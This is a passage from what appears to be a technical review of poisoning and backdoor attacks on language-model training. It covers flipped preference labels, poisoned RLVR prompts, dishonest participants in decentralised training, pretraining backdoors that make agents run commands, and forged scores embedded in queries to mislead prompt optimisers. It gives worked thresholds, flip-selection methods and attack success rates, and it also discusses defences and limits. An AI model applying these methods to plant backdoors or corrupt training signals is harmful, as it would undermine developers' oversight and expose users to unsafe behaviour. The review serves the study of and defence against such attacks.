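The ranges give the attack success rate across the three subjects. Poisoning raised the average rate by 54 percentage points, from 15% to 69%. The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss of safety, doesn't follow from these results.

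The success rates are also higher than the share of individual answers that were harmful, because the researchers drew eight answers to each request and counted a success if any one was harmful. If every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, a 69% success rate would require only 14% of answers to be harmful. The true share is probably higher, since some requests are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the paper reports that the mean of its distribution of harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35. If that mean is the share of harmful samples, about one answer in three was harmful after the rise.

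Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored almost the same as models trained on clean data. Their scores on a combined test of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones differed by at most 0.6 points. The models scored only 28% to 38% on this test even before training, so it's unclear how well it would have detected a general loss of safety. Accuracy in mathematics, science and programming changed by at most 1.4 points, and usually by less than half a point.

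The backdoor also spread beyond the kinds of request used in training. On tests of harmful actions by AI agents and of dangerous code, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time with Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 38.9% for a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned backdoor succeeded more often on requests like those used in training, at 78.8% against 68.9%. This matches Rando and Tramèr's finding that supervised fine-tuning taught narrower behaviour than reinforcement learning did. Long reasoning didn't protect a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful answers in 84.2% of triggered tests after poisoned mathematics training, and did so slightly more often when it reasoned at greater length.

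The researchers concede that the attack's long instructions are easier to detect than a short trigger. Harmful requests also stand out in a mathematics dataset, so a developer could delete any that a filter found, which isn't possible in safety training. The researchers did not test such a filter. The experiment still shows that training can be unsafe even when nobody has tampered with the reward, since inspecting the checker would have revealed nothing wrong.

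### When strangers supply the answers

Developers usually generate the answers for RLVR on computers they control. In decentralised training, separate participants generate answers with their own copies of the model and send one another the text. Each participant then checks all the answers and trains on them. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested what a dishonest participant could do in this arrangement.

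The attacker submits answers that reach the correct result but contain extra text. GRPO gives a single advantage to the whole answer, so training reinforces the extra text along with the solution. A dishonest participant can therefore add a phrase that the model never writes, which couldn't appear in a rewarded answer in ordinary RLVR. An attacker on DPO can similarly supply the winning answer.

Suppose a group has 12 answers, three of them from the attacker. The attacker's three answers are all correct, and so are three of the nine honest ones. Each of the six correct answers has an advantage of 1, and the attacker's three contain the planted phrase. The honest models therefore learn the phrase while they learn to solve the problem.

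In the main experiments, four participants trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of the four was dishonest. The researchers averaged the results of five runs of each attack. The first attack planted a harmless phrase, which appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers within 40 training steps. A second, which taught them that two and two make five, succeeded about 90% of the time. A third made them import, in over half of their programs, a software library that the attacker might own. A fourth more than doubled the length of their answers.

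The attacker's share of the answers mattered most when all participants answered the same prompts, and the phrase attack failed when that share was very low. When participants answered different prompts, the arithmetic attack still worked at lower rates, because the attacker supplied every answer in its own groups. Hiding the reference solutions from participants didn't help against the two attacks tested that way. The attacker instead generated several solutions and used the most common result as its guess.

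Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first rejected any answer containing a token that was not among the model's 50 most likely at that point. It stopped the phrase and the imported library, but not the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is likely enough to be among the 50. It also requires all participants to have the same model. The second defence used a larger language model as a judge. It stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 steps. However, in a separate test the judge accepted only about 75% of good solutions. Neither defence stopped the attack on length, since an honest model may also write long correct answers.

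A company that generates all its own answers isn't exposed to this attack. Blagoev and colleagues knew of a few decentralised systems in testing, but none that paid participants.

### What each method leaves exposed

| Method | Preference labels | Prompts | Answers used for training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | Exposed | Exposed | Written by the model | Learned from the labels |
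| DPO | Exposed | Exposed, as part of the pairs | Exposed, as part of the pairs | No separate reward |
| RLVR on the developer's computers | None | Exposed | Written by the model | Set by a checker and reference answers |
| Decentralised RLVR | None | Exposed if the shared dataset is | Exposed to every participant | Set by a checker and reference answers |

None of these experiments attacked the checker or its reference answers. Checkers make mistakes even without an attacker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward rose during training while its correctness fell, because the checker accepted answers that failed the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found the same pattern with realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands to other software. It recommends testing checkers with deliberately awkward inputs before training.

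A checker that marks only the final result also leaves the rest of the answer unchecked. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), such a checker had to choose between explanations that gave the real reasons for a decision and explanations that didn't. It chose wrongly 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The harmful text in *Backdoors in RLVR* and the planted phrases in decentralised training both depend on the rest of the answer going unchecked.

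Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct the training signal from a faulty checker using two rates, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. Deliberate errors would be harder to correct this way, because an attacker could choose which wrong answers to accept. *Wrong the Same Way* held the rate of wrongly accepted answers constant and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. As with flipped labels, a few errors that all reward the same behaviour can matter more than many scattered ones.

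## How little poison is enough?

The attacks described so far needed between 0.5% and 25% of the data to be poisoned. Much of that variation comes from differences in the attackers' goals. Simple mathematical models of training help explain it, because researchers can use them to calculate exactly what one flipped label does.

### The effect of one flipped label

Suppose a language model judges each possible answer by its features, such as its length, its tone or whether it refuses. The list φ(x, y) holds the features of answer y to prompt x, and a list of weights θ records how strongly the model favours each one. A log-linear policy gives the answer the probability

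π(y|x) = e^(θ·φ(x, y)) / Z(x),

where θ·φ means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Real language models are more complicated, since training changes the features as well as the weights.

DPO compares how much the probabilities of the winner and the loser have grown since training began. If the starting model has the same form, with weights θ₀, then Z(x) cancels and the winner leads by

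m = β(θ − θ₀)·Δφ

points, where Δφ is the winner's features minus the loser's. The loss is −log σ(m) for the honest label and −log σ(−m) for the flipped one. The gradient is the list of slopes that tells training how to change each weight. For the two labels it is

honest: −(1 − σ(m)) βΔφ

flipped: σ(m) βΔφ.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves βΔφ, which doesn't depend on the lead m or the current weights. In the earlier soup example, the slope was 0.27 for the honest label and 0.73 for the flipped one. The two slopes always sum to one, so flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount whether the model is undecided or nearly certain.

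The same holds for a linear reward model, which scores an answer as θ·φ. Its loss is −log σ(θ·Δφ), and flipping a label changes the gradient by Δφ.

### Why a general preference is expensive to reverse

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs that all have the same Δφ, and 900 of the labels favour the safe answer. When the model has no preference, σ(m) is 0.5, so the 900 safe labels contribute −450βΔφ to the gradient and the other 100 contribute +50βΔφ. The total of −400βΔφ pushes the model towards the safe answer. Flipping a safe label adds βΔφ to this total. After 400 flips the contributions cancel, and the 401st makes the model prefer the harmful answer, by 501 labels to 499. To make the model favour the harmful answer as strongly as it had favoured the safe one, the attacker would have to flip 800 labels in total.

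An attacker who can only add pairs needs even more, because a new pair doesn't remove an honest vote. Here the attacker would need to add 801 pairs to outvote the 900 safe labels. With ten times as much honest data, both attacks would need about ten times as much poison.

Nika and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about injected pairs in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, which also assumes log-linear policies and an attacker with a particular target policy. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Nika and colleagues show that the attacker must add many pairs, and that the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

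A trigger avoids this problem because honest pairs without the secret word don't affect that word's weight. In the earlier example with ten triggered pairs, eight bad labels were enough no matter how many clean pairs the developer had. But an attacker who can only flip labels has to use a trigger that is already in the data, as in *RLHFPoison*.

### Finding the most useful labels to flip

Real pairs differ, so some flips achieve more than others. Yang and colleagues treat choosing the flips as a geometry problem. The attacker picks the weights they want the trained model to have and calculates the gradient g that the clean data would produce at those weights. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the attacker needs a few flips whose shifts to the gradient add up to −g, like arrows from a large pile that reach a given point when laid end to end.

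This calculation assumes a log-linear model trained with DPO until the loss reaches its minimum, with a penalty on large weight changes that guarantees a single minimum. The attacker must know the whole dataset and the features of every answer. For other models, a flip still has an exact effect on the gradient, but that effect generally depends on the current weights, so the attacker can't calculate it once in advance.

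Yang and colleagues first prove a minimum. They scale the features so that no list is longer than 1, which means that no shift is longer than 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

‖g‖ / 2β

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. In the example with 1,000 pairs, leaving out the penalty, making the model undecided requires a shift of length 400β‖Δφ‖. If the two answers differ as much as the scale allows, ‖Δφ‖ is 2 and the formula gives 400 flips, which is exactly right. If ‖Δφ‖ is 0.5, the formula gives only 100, although the attacker would still need 400. The true cost can therefore be far above the minimum.

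No known method finds the smallest set of flips quickly in every case, so the paper offers two approximate methods. The simpler one, Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A), works within a fixed budget. It picks the shift most closely aligned with what remains of the target, subtracts it and repeats. Yang and colleagues prove that it finds the right K flips when no two shifts point in very similar directions, provided those flips exist and any remaining error is small. If all the shifts have the same length, the largest cosine between any two must be below 1/(2K − 1). For ten flips the limit is 0.053, which is hard to meet in a dataset where people ask similar questions. The method often works without the guarantee. In a test with 200 random shifts, the proof covered only three flips, but accuracy declined gradually beyond that.

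The second method, Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A), searches for whole-number combinations of shifts and adds a penalty M for each label used. A large enough M guarantees that the best combination uses no label more than once, while a small enough M guarantees that it reaches the target with the fewest flips. In the paper's synthetic test, the first guarantee required an M of at least 1.69 and the second an M below about 0.68, so no value of M gave both guarantees. The method still found nearly all the right labels when M was small.

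The same geometry can rule out an attack. Suppose each flip shifts the gradient by a vector of length 1, and the largest cosine between any two of these vectors is 0.2. Ten flips can then move the gradient by at most √(10 + 0.2 × 90), or about 5.3. They therefore cannot reach a target that needs a larger shift, whatever method the attacker uses. A developer could use this calculation to show that a particular attack would fail, but would have to repeat it for every target of concern.

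Yang and colleagues also tested their methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They flipped seven of 50 labels, calculated the resulting target and used both methods to try to recover the flips. Both found all seven. The retrained policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean policy. This confirms the calculations, but a solution was certain to exist because the researchers had built the target from a set of flips. We can't tell from this test how many flips it would take to make a chatbot give harmful advice.

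### Doing the same damage with fewer flips

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attack that already works could produce the same reward model with fewer flipped labels. Its main theory assumes that the reward model's features are fixed and that training adjusts only the weights, reaching the exact minimum of the training loss. The attacker can see the whole dataset but can change only the labels. To simplify the mathematics, the theory also allows fractional labels, such as 0.7 when seven out of ten annotators prefer the first answer.

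Let pᵢ be the label of pair i, and qᵢ the probability that the trained reward model gives to the first answer. At the minimum of the loss,

Σ qᵢΔφᵢ = Σ pᵢΔφᵢ.

The labels therefore affect the reward model only through the sum on the right, which has one entry per feature. Two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. If length were the only feature, flipping the label on one pair whose answers differ by 200 words would have the same effect as flipping the labels on two pairs whose answers differ by 100 words each. When there are many more pairs than features, many such substitutions are possible, and a standard optimisation program can find the one that flips the fewest labels.

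The paper's lower bound counts only the part of an attack that affects this sum. Write dᵢ for that part of the change to label i. The attack then costs at least

Σ dᵢ² / max |dᵢ|

flips. The upper bound never exceeds the cost of the original attack. It can be lower when several annotators label each pair, but with a single yes-or-no label per pair the formula simply returns the original cost. In tests on synthetic data, the cheapest attack always fell between the lower bound and Σ|dᵢ|, which were a factor of three or four apart. The savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

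Under the same assumptions, attacking a reward model with more features takes at least as much poisoned data. The guarantee no longer holds if training also changes the features. Several reward models may then fit the labels equally well, and the attacker can't be sure which one training will produce.

Kusaka and colleagues tried the method on full language models anyway. They began with the RankPoison attack from *RLHFPoison*, which flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer, then trained with DPO on a version with fewer flipped labels. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

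| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

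The method reduced the number of flips more on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907 in this version. It gave no reduction on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features. But the attack also became weaker on HH-RLHF. With 30% fewer flips, Phi-3.5-mini lost about half of the added length. The drops for the two Llama models are smaller than the uncertainty in the original results, so they may be due to chance.

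The paper's main comparison is with the full 5% attack. A comparison with the same attack cut to 3.5% would have shown whether choosing flips cleverly was better than just making fewer of them. Even the smallest version on HH-RLHF changed about 5,600 labels, so an attack without a trigger would still be too large for one annotator to carry out.

### What PoisonBench measured

*PoisonBench* tested two attacks on 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Both attacks use a trigger, and the developer trains on the poisoned pairs with DPO. The first attack, described earlier, plants mentions of a chosen name or topic.

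The second, called alignment deterioration, poisons 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each answer separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it follows instructions. The attacker chooses one of these qualities and, whenever the trigger appears, marks the answer that scores worse on it as the winner. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by between 21 and 58 points, while honesty fell by between 0.2 and 12. The same share of poisoned data can therefore seriously damage one quality and hardly affect another.

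The choice of trigger made an even larger difference. With 3% of the pairs poisoned and Tesla as the target, the rate at which Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla rose by 5.6 percentage points when the trigger was a common question and by 96.6 points when it was an out-of-place word. Phrases that didn't fit the surrounding text tended to work best, probably because clean pairs rarely contain them, but people would also notice them more easily.

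Model size had no consistent effect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, mentions rose by an average of 8 points for the smallest model, 31 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the largest.

The researchers also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and reported a log-linear relation between the rate r and the frequency f with which the model mentions the target. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the fitted equation is

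log f = 153.99r − 7.36.

The equation has an R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But if the logarithm is natural and f is a fraction of answers, the equation gives a frequency of only 6.5% at a poisoning rate of 3%, while the paper's main test at that rate found a rise of 64.8 points. At 5%, the equation gives an impossible 140%. The form of the relation is also somewhat uncertain, because a footnote says that both axes of the graph are logarithmic. A straight line on such a graph would make the frequency proportional to a power of r, which is a different equation.

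The published equation implies that a tiny amount of poison has little effect. Raising the poisoning rate from zero to 0.1% would increase the frequency by 17%, from about 0.064% of answers to 0.074%, while going from 1.5% to 3% would multiply it by ten. Yet the paper concludes from this relation that even a tiny amount of poison can have a large effect. The experiment is good evidence that more poison makes this attack stronger, but the equation can't be relied on to predict how strong it would be at untested rates.

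### Does the share or the number matter?

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, when a model learns to continue text from a huge collection. The number stayed roughly the same for larger models, although they were trained on far more clean text. If the same were true of preference training, an attacker would need to poison only a few hundred examples rather than 1% of the dataset.

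The preference experiments don't directly show whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. *PoisonBench*, Rando and Tramèr, and Pathmanathan and colleagues all varied the share within a dataset of fixed size, so the number rose with it. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) offers a better clue from supervised fine-tuning, where it kept a handful of poisoned examples fixed and doubled the clean data. The attack's success rate fell to zero when every training step used the whole dataset, but still reached up to 71% in individual runs when each step used a small batch, as is usual in practice.

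A short calculation suggests why. Suppose k of N examples carry poison. A step that averages over the whole dataset gives the poison a weight of k/N, and each pass through the data is one step. After E passes, the total weight of the poison is

E × k/N,

which depends on the share. With batches of size B, each pass has N/B steps. The total becomes

E × (N/B) × (k/N) = E × k/B,

and the size of the dataset has cancelled. Only the number of poisoned examples matters. (The calculation assumes that the learning rate stays the same and that the clean examples neither help nor hinder the attack.)

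That last assumption is roughly right for a secret word, since few clean examples contain it. This fits the result in *Backdoors in RLVR* that 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well with different amounts of clean data. The assumption is wrong for a general preference, because every honest label about the same quality counteracts the poisoned ones. The attacker who had to flip 401 of 1,000 labels would have to flip about 4,001 of 10,000. The most informative figure is therefore the poisoned share of the examples relevant to the planted behaviour, which few papers report.

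The figure of 250 doesn't apply to preference data, even for attacks with a trigger. 250 pairs would be about 0.6% of the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. At 0.5%, their attack badly damaged the reward model but did not carry over to the language model. In the DPO experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, poisoning a random 0.5% of the data had almost no effect.

One reason is that a pretraining document contains the text the attacker wants the model to learn, and training makes that text more probable word by word. A poisoned preference pair only marks one answer as better than another, and with PPO the model must still produce the bad answer itself. Safety training also directly discourages harmful answers, whereas little in ordinary web text would teach a model not to respond to a meaningless trigger. The 2025 backdoor only made models write gibberish, which is probably easier to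 teach than harmful advice on any subject.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an assistant run an attacker's command. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR to turn the models into assistants that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of folder name, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. That implies an average success rate of at least 8% per attempt. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the model ran the command at least once for only 10.5% of prompts. In *PoisonBench*, by contrast, unusual triggers worked best.

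All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text, yet the result with the folder name was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Neither the share nor the amount of poisoned text explains that difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training.

DPO barely affected this backdoor, which succeeded on 92.0% of prompts before it and 91.3% after. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean DPO almost eliminated a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning, although both teams used preference data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. The results may differ because those preferences teach a model to avoid harmful answers, which counteracts a backdoor for harmful answers but has little to do with running a command in a particular folder. Hu and colleagues also planted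 their backdoor earlier and with far more text, which could also explain the difference.

### Same number of examples, very different results

Most poisoning studies choose the poisoned examples at random and report the result as the effect of that poisoning rate. Muhamed and colleagues show that this can be misleading because the choice of examples also matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three backdoors: refusing harmless requests, giving a destructive computer command instead of an answer, and agreeing to harmful requests. Across these settings, success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned, even though the number of poisoned examples was fixed in each setting.

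Part of that range comes from differences between the three backdoors, but the range within a single backdoor was nearly as wide. The small version of the refusal test mixed four poisoned examples with 200 clean ones. Random sets of four succeeded 4% of the time on average, and a carefully chosen set succeeded 72%. In the larger version, with nine poisoned examples and 900 clean ones, the figures were 20% and 80%.

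The researchers found the strong sets with a method called SAILS. It fine-tunes and tests the model on several hundred random sets, then trains a small language model to predict from a set's text how well the set will work. This predictor can score 500,000 new sets in each round. SAILS tests ten of them, mostly the highest-scoring, and uses the results to improve the predictor. The small tests used 1,500 fine-tuning runs in total. Picking the best of 1,500 random sets instead gave a success rate of 39% on the refusal task, so the predictor accounts for much of the gain.

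Methods that rate each example separately did worse because the examples interact. In the refusal test, building the set one example at a time gave success rates of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best example achieved nothing, and the four examples that worked best individually reached only 49%. Adding up separate effects, as the geometric attack of Yang and colleagues does with its shifts, is therefore unreliable in a real language model.

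An attacker without access to the developer's model can still gain something from this kind of search. Sets of examples chosen for Llama-3-8B did better than random ones on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors, and on four of nine for the third. Muhamed and colleagues also tested Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, where they could only submit training data and test the result. In 200 runs, they found a two-example set that succeeded 72% of the time, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs.

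These experiments poisoned supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies the attacker's text, and used very small clean datasets. They don't show that two or nine bad preference pairs could plant a backdoor. With preference data, choosing the poisoned examples carefully has so far helped attackers more against DPO than against RLHF. Still, a developer who tests one randomly chosen set of poisoned examples at 1% of the data and sees no effect has learned little about what a determined attacker could do with the same amount.

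### Spreading the poison over two stages

The threshold also depends on whether other stages of training are poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for cases where poison in one stage looks harmless until it is combined with poison in another, as happened in their PPO experiments. The term fits DPO less well, since poisoned preference pairs alone produced a strong backdoor there.

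With DPO on Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples and 0.5% of the preference pairs succeeded on only 60.8% of triggered prompts. The earlier attack, which poisoned 0.5% and 1% respectively, succeeded on all of them. Sanderson and colleagues say the weaker attack had the larger budget, but it probably used only about 300 poisoned examples, compared with roughly 450 for the stronger one.

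The preference pairs seem to have done most of the work, since poisoning even 4% of the refusal examples achieved nothing by itself.

Two attackers who didn't coordinate did more damage when the model was trained with DPO than with PPO. In a test on Llama-3 8B, one attacker poisoned 1% of the refusal examples and another poisoned 1% of the DPO pairs, each with a different trigger. Without a trigger, the answers had an average safety score of 1.14. The first attacker's trigger lowered it slightly, to 0.44, and the second's lowered it to −5.23. With both triggers in the prompt, the result was close to the second trigger's alone.

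The order of the stages also mattered. In a longer sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO with a poisoned reward model, unlike the earlier one planted only during fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't judge a 1% poisoning rate in one dataset without knowing what the other datasets contain and which the model will see last.

### Comparing the rates

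The table gives the denominator for each rate. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the rate and the size of the dataset. The results measure different things, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a more efficient attack.

| Study and method | Attacker's goal | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Score harmful answers higher after a trigger | 0.5% of preference pairs (about 212) | Right on 42.5% of triggered pairs |
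| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | Harmful answers to any request after a trigger | 5% of preference pairs (about 2,130) | Backdoor appeared in the language model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% of preference pairs (about 212), selected using the target model | Clearly more harmful answers |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | 1.5% of preference pairs (about 640) | 92.8% success on the smallest model |
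| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | 2% of refusal examples (90) and 5% of preference pairs | Worked on the larger models, not the smallest |
| *PoisonBench*, DPO | Mention a chosen name or topic after a trigger | 3% of HH-RLHF pairs (about 4,800) | Mentions up by 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| *PoisonBench*, DPO | Less helpful answers after a trigger | 5% of UltraFeedback pairs | Helpfulness down by 21 to 58 points |
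| Baumgärtner and colleagues, best-of-N | Praise or criticise a target without a trigger | 1% or 4.6% of preference pairs, plus 5.1% or 2.3% of fine-tuning answers | 18 of 24 attacks met the researchers' standard |
| Kusaka and colleagues, DPO | Longer answers without a trigger | 3.5% to 4% of HH-RLHF labels (about 5,600 to 6,400) | Answers 27% to 127% longer |
| *Backdoors in RLVR* | Harmful answers after a trigger | 1.5% to 2.4% of training prompts (200) | 69% average success, counting any of eight attempts |
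| Muhamed and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Refuse harmless requests after a trigger | 1% of fine-tuning examples (9), selected by search | 80% success, against 20% for random sets |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Run the attacker's command after a trigger | 0.1% of pretraining tokens (about 100 million) | 92.7% success, counting any of 32 attempts |

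## How do fake feedback tokens mislead a prompt optimiser?

Poisoning rates from preference training are a poor guide to the risk for prompt optimisers, because an optimiser can rewrite a system prompt after reading only ten scored examples. To mislead it, a forged score only has to look informative beside the few real scores in the same batch.

### A forged score in a batch of recipes

Suppose the company with the cooking assistant now tunes the assistant's system prompt without changing its weights. A reward model rates each recipe from 0 to 10. The optimiser then receives a batch of ten queries, with their recipes and ratings, as one text. The spice merchant has no access to the ratings, but anyone can ask for a recipe, and some of the merchant's queries end up in the batch.

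The merchant has asked around and learned which dishes the assistant already seasons with paprika. The merchant requests three of these and ends each request with a line that looks like a rating of 10. Two more requests, for dishes without paprika, end with a line that looks like a rating of 0. The other five requests come from ordinary customers.

| Queries | Paprika in the recipe | Forged rating inside the query | Real rating |
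|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the merchant | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| Two from the merchant | No | 0 | 7 |
| Five from customers | No | None | 7 |

On the real ratings, paprika recipes did one point worse than the others, so an honest reading of the batch gives no reason to recommend paprika. But suppose the optimiser gives a forged rating a weight of w, and the real rating beside it a weight of 1 − w. The paprika recipes then average 6 + 4w and the other seven average 7 − 2w. Paprika leads by

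(6 + 4w) − (7 − 2w) = 6w − 1

points, which is positive as soon as w exceeds one-sixth. The optimiser doesn't have to mistake the forgery for the real rating. It only has to give the forgery a little credit, and the next system prompt may tell the assistant to add smoked paprika to savoury dishes. The two forged zeros help, since without them w would have to exceed one-quarter. (A language model doesn't calculate averages like this, so the threshold is only an illustration.)

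The real ratings may then fall because other customers' omelettes taste of paprika. The optimiser may delete the line at the next step, unless the merchant has forged ratings in that batch too. An attack's effect on a prompt can therefore appear at one step and disappear at the next.

TextGrad, the optimiser in most of the experiments on this attack, borrows its vocabulary from the training of neural networks. Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026), in *CPInj*, write out its steps. The assistant answers query x under prompt p, which gives answer r, and an evaluation E of that answer follows. A language model then writes advice on how the answer should improve, and further calls turn this into advice on the prompt and finally into a new prompt. The notation imitates the chain rule of calculus:

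∂E/∂p = ∂E/∂r · ∂r/∂p.

In TextGrad, each "derivative" is a passage of advice, and multiplying two of them means giving the model one to use in writing the next. TextGrad's equation has no equivalent of the drift penalty in the RLHF objective, so nothing in it limits how much one misleading example can change the prompt.

The labels on genuine feedback can be easy to imitate. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), for example, includes optimiser instructions that put the evaluator's comments between tags labelled as feedback. A user can type similar tags into a query.

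### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on HarmBench, a public set of requests that a safe assistant should refuse. They split it at random into 100 requests for optimisation and 300 for testing. GPT-4.1 was both the assistant and the optimiser, and the starting system prompt contained only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Each optimisation request came up five times on average in a 50-step run.

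After each step, a classifier combined with fixed rules judged which answers to the test requests were harmful. The ASR is the share of answers judged harmful, and ΔASR is its peak minus its starting value. The table lists all nine conditions. Because of rounding, a few figures differ by 0.01 from what subtraction would give.

| Condition | Score given to the optimiser | ASR before | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
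|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries only | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries only | Beaver reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Harmful queries only | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Attacker controls the real score | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Attacker controls the real score, Trace optimiser | Harmfulness | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Fake feedback | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
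| Fake feedback | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Fake feedback, 10% harmful queries | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Fake feedback, with highlighting defence | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

In eight of the nine runs, every query was a harmful request. That is a severe test, because a company's customers mostly make harmless requests.

The paper came out as a preprint in October 2025 and at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. In the published abstract, Zhao and colleagues kept the main figures of 0.48, 0.23 and 0.07 but corrected a confusing comparison. The preprint contrasted manipulated feedback with "injected queries", although fake feedback itself arrives inside a query. The published abstract contrasts manipulated feedback with "query poisoning alone".

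### Why the choice of score mattered so much

With the helpfulness score, harmful queries made the assistant slightly safer. The ΔASR was −0.02, meaning the ASR stayed below its starting value at all 50 steps. After the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to put safety first and refuse harmful requests, even though its instructions mentioned only helpfulness.

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness score also measured harmlessness. Suppose a score equals u − λh, where u is how useful an answer is to the person asking, h is how harmful it is, and λ is how heavily the score penalises harm. Compared with a refusal, a harmful answer adds some usefulness Δu and some harm Δh. The score favours the harmful answer only when

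Δu > λΔh.

If the answer adds 3 points of usefulness and 2 of harm, a λ of 2 lowers its score by 1 point and a λ of 0.5 raises it by 2. A reward model for helpfulness can easily acquire a penalty like this unintentionally, because people who compare whole answers may mark down one that assists a crime, even if they are supposed to judge only helpfulness.

To test the idea, the team replaced the helpfulness score with two others that they expected to penalise harm less. One was the correctness score from the same reward model, which also rates answers on coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other came from a Beaver reward model. ΔASR rose to 0.18 with the correctness score and 0.16 with the Beaver score. The correctness result makes sense, since a refusal contains few facts to get right.

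The optimiser received harmful requests in all three runs, so their presence alone cannot explain why the first run became safer. But the explanation based on λ is still an inference, because the experiment didn't measure how much each score penalised harm. The team could have measured this by scoring a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request.

Nobody had tampered with a score or added a fake one in the two runs that became less safe. The highest ASR was 5% when the developer used the helpfulness score and 27% when the developer used the correctness score from the same reward model. A developer might well choose correctness for an assistant that answers technical questions. The protection from the helpfulness score is also accidental, and it would probably not extend to a harm that its training data rarely penalised, such as biased product advice.

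### Control of the real score

In the next experiment, the attacker controlled the scoring service. The optimiser still had instructions to make the assistant more helpful, but the numbers it received now measured harmfulness. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7% to a peak of 54%. The system prompt at that peak told the assistant to ignore its internal safety protocols.

The attacker sent only numbers, with no instructions or arguments. GPT-4.1 looked at a few scored answers at a time, worked out which kind scored higher, and wrote a general rule to produce more of that kind. The scores are also hard to audit, because a 0.9 from a corrupt service looks the same as an honest one. Someone who controls the reference answers behind an automatic grader would have similar power.

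Trace, an optimiser that works differently from TextGrad, reached almost the same peak, which is evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one tool. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) adds indirect support. It deliberately used prompt optimisers to look for unsafe behaviour, and found that judged danger rose with several optimisers and model families, most of all in models with public weights.

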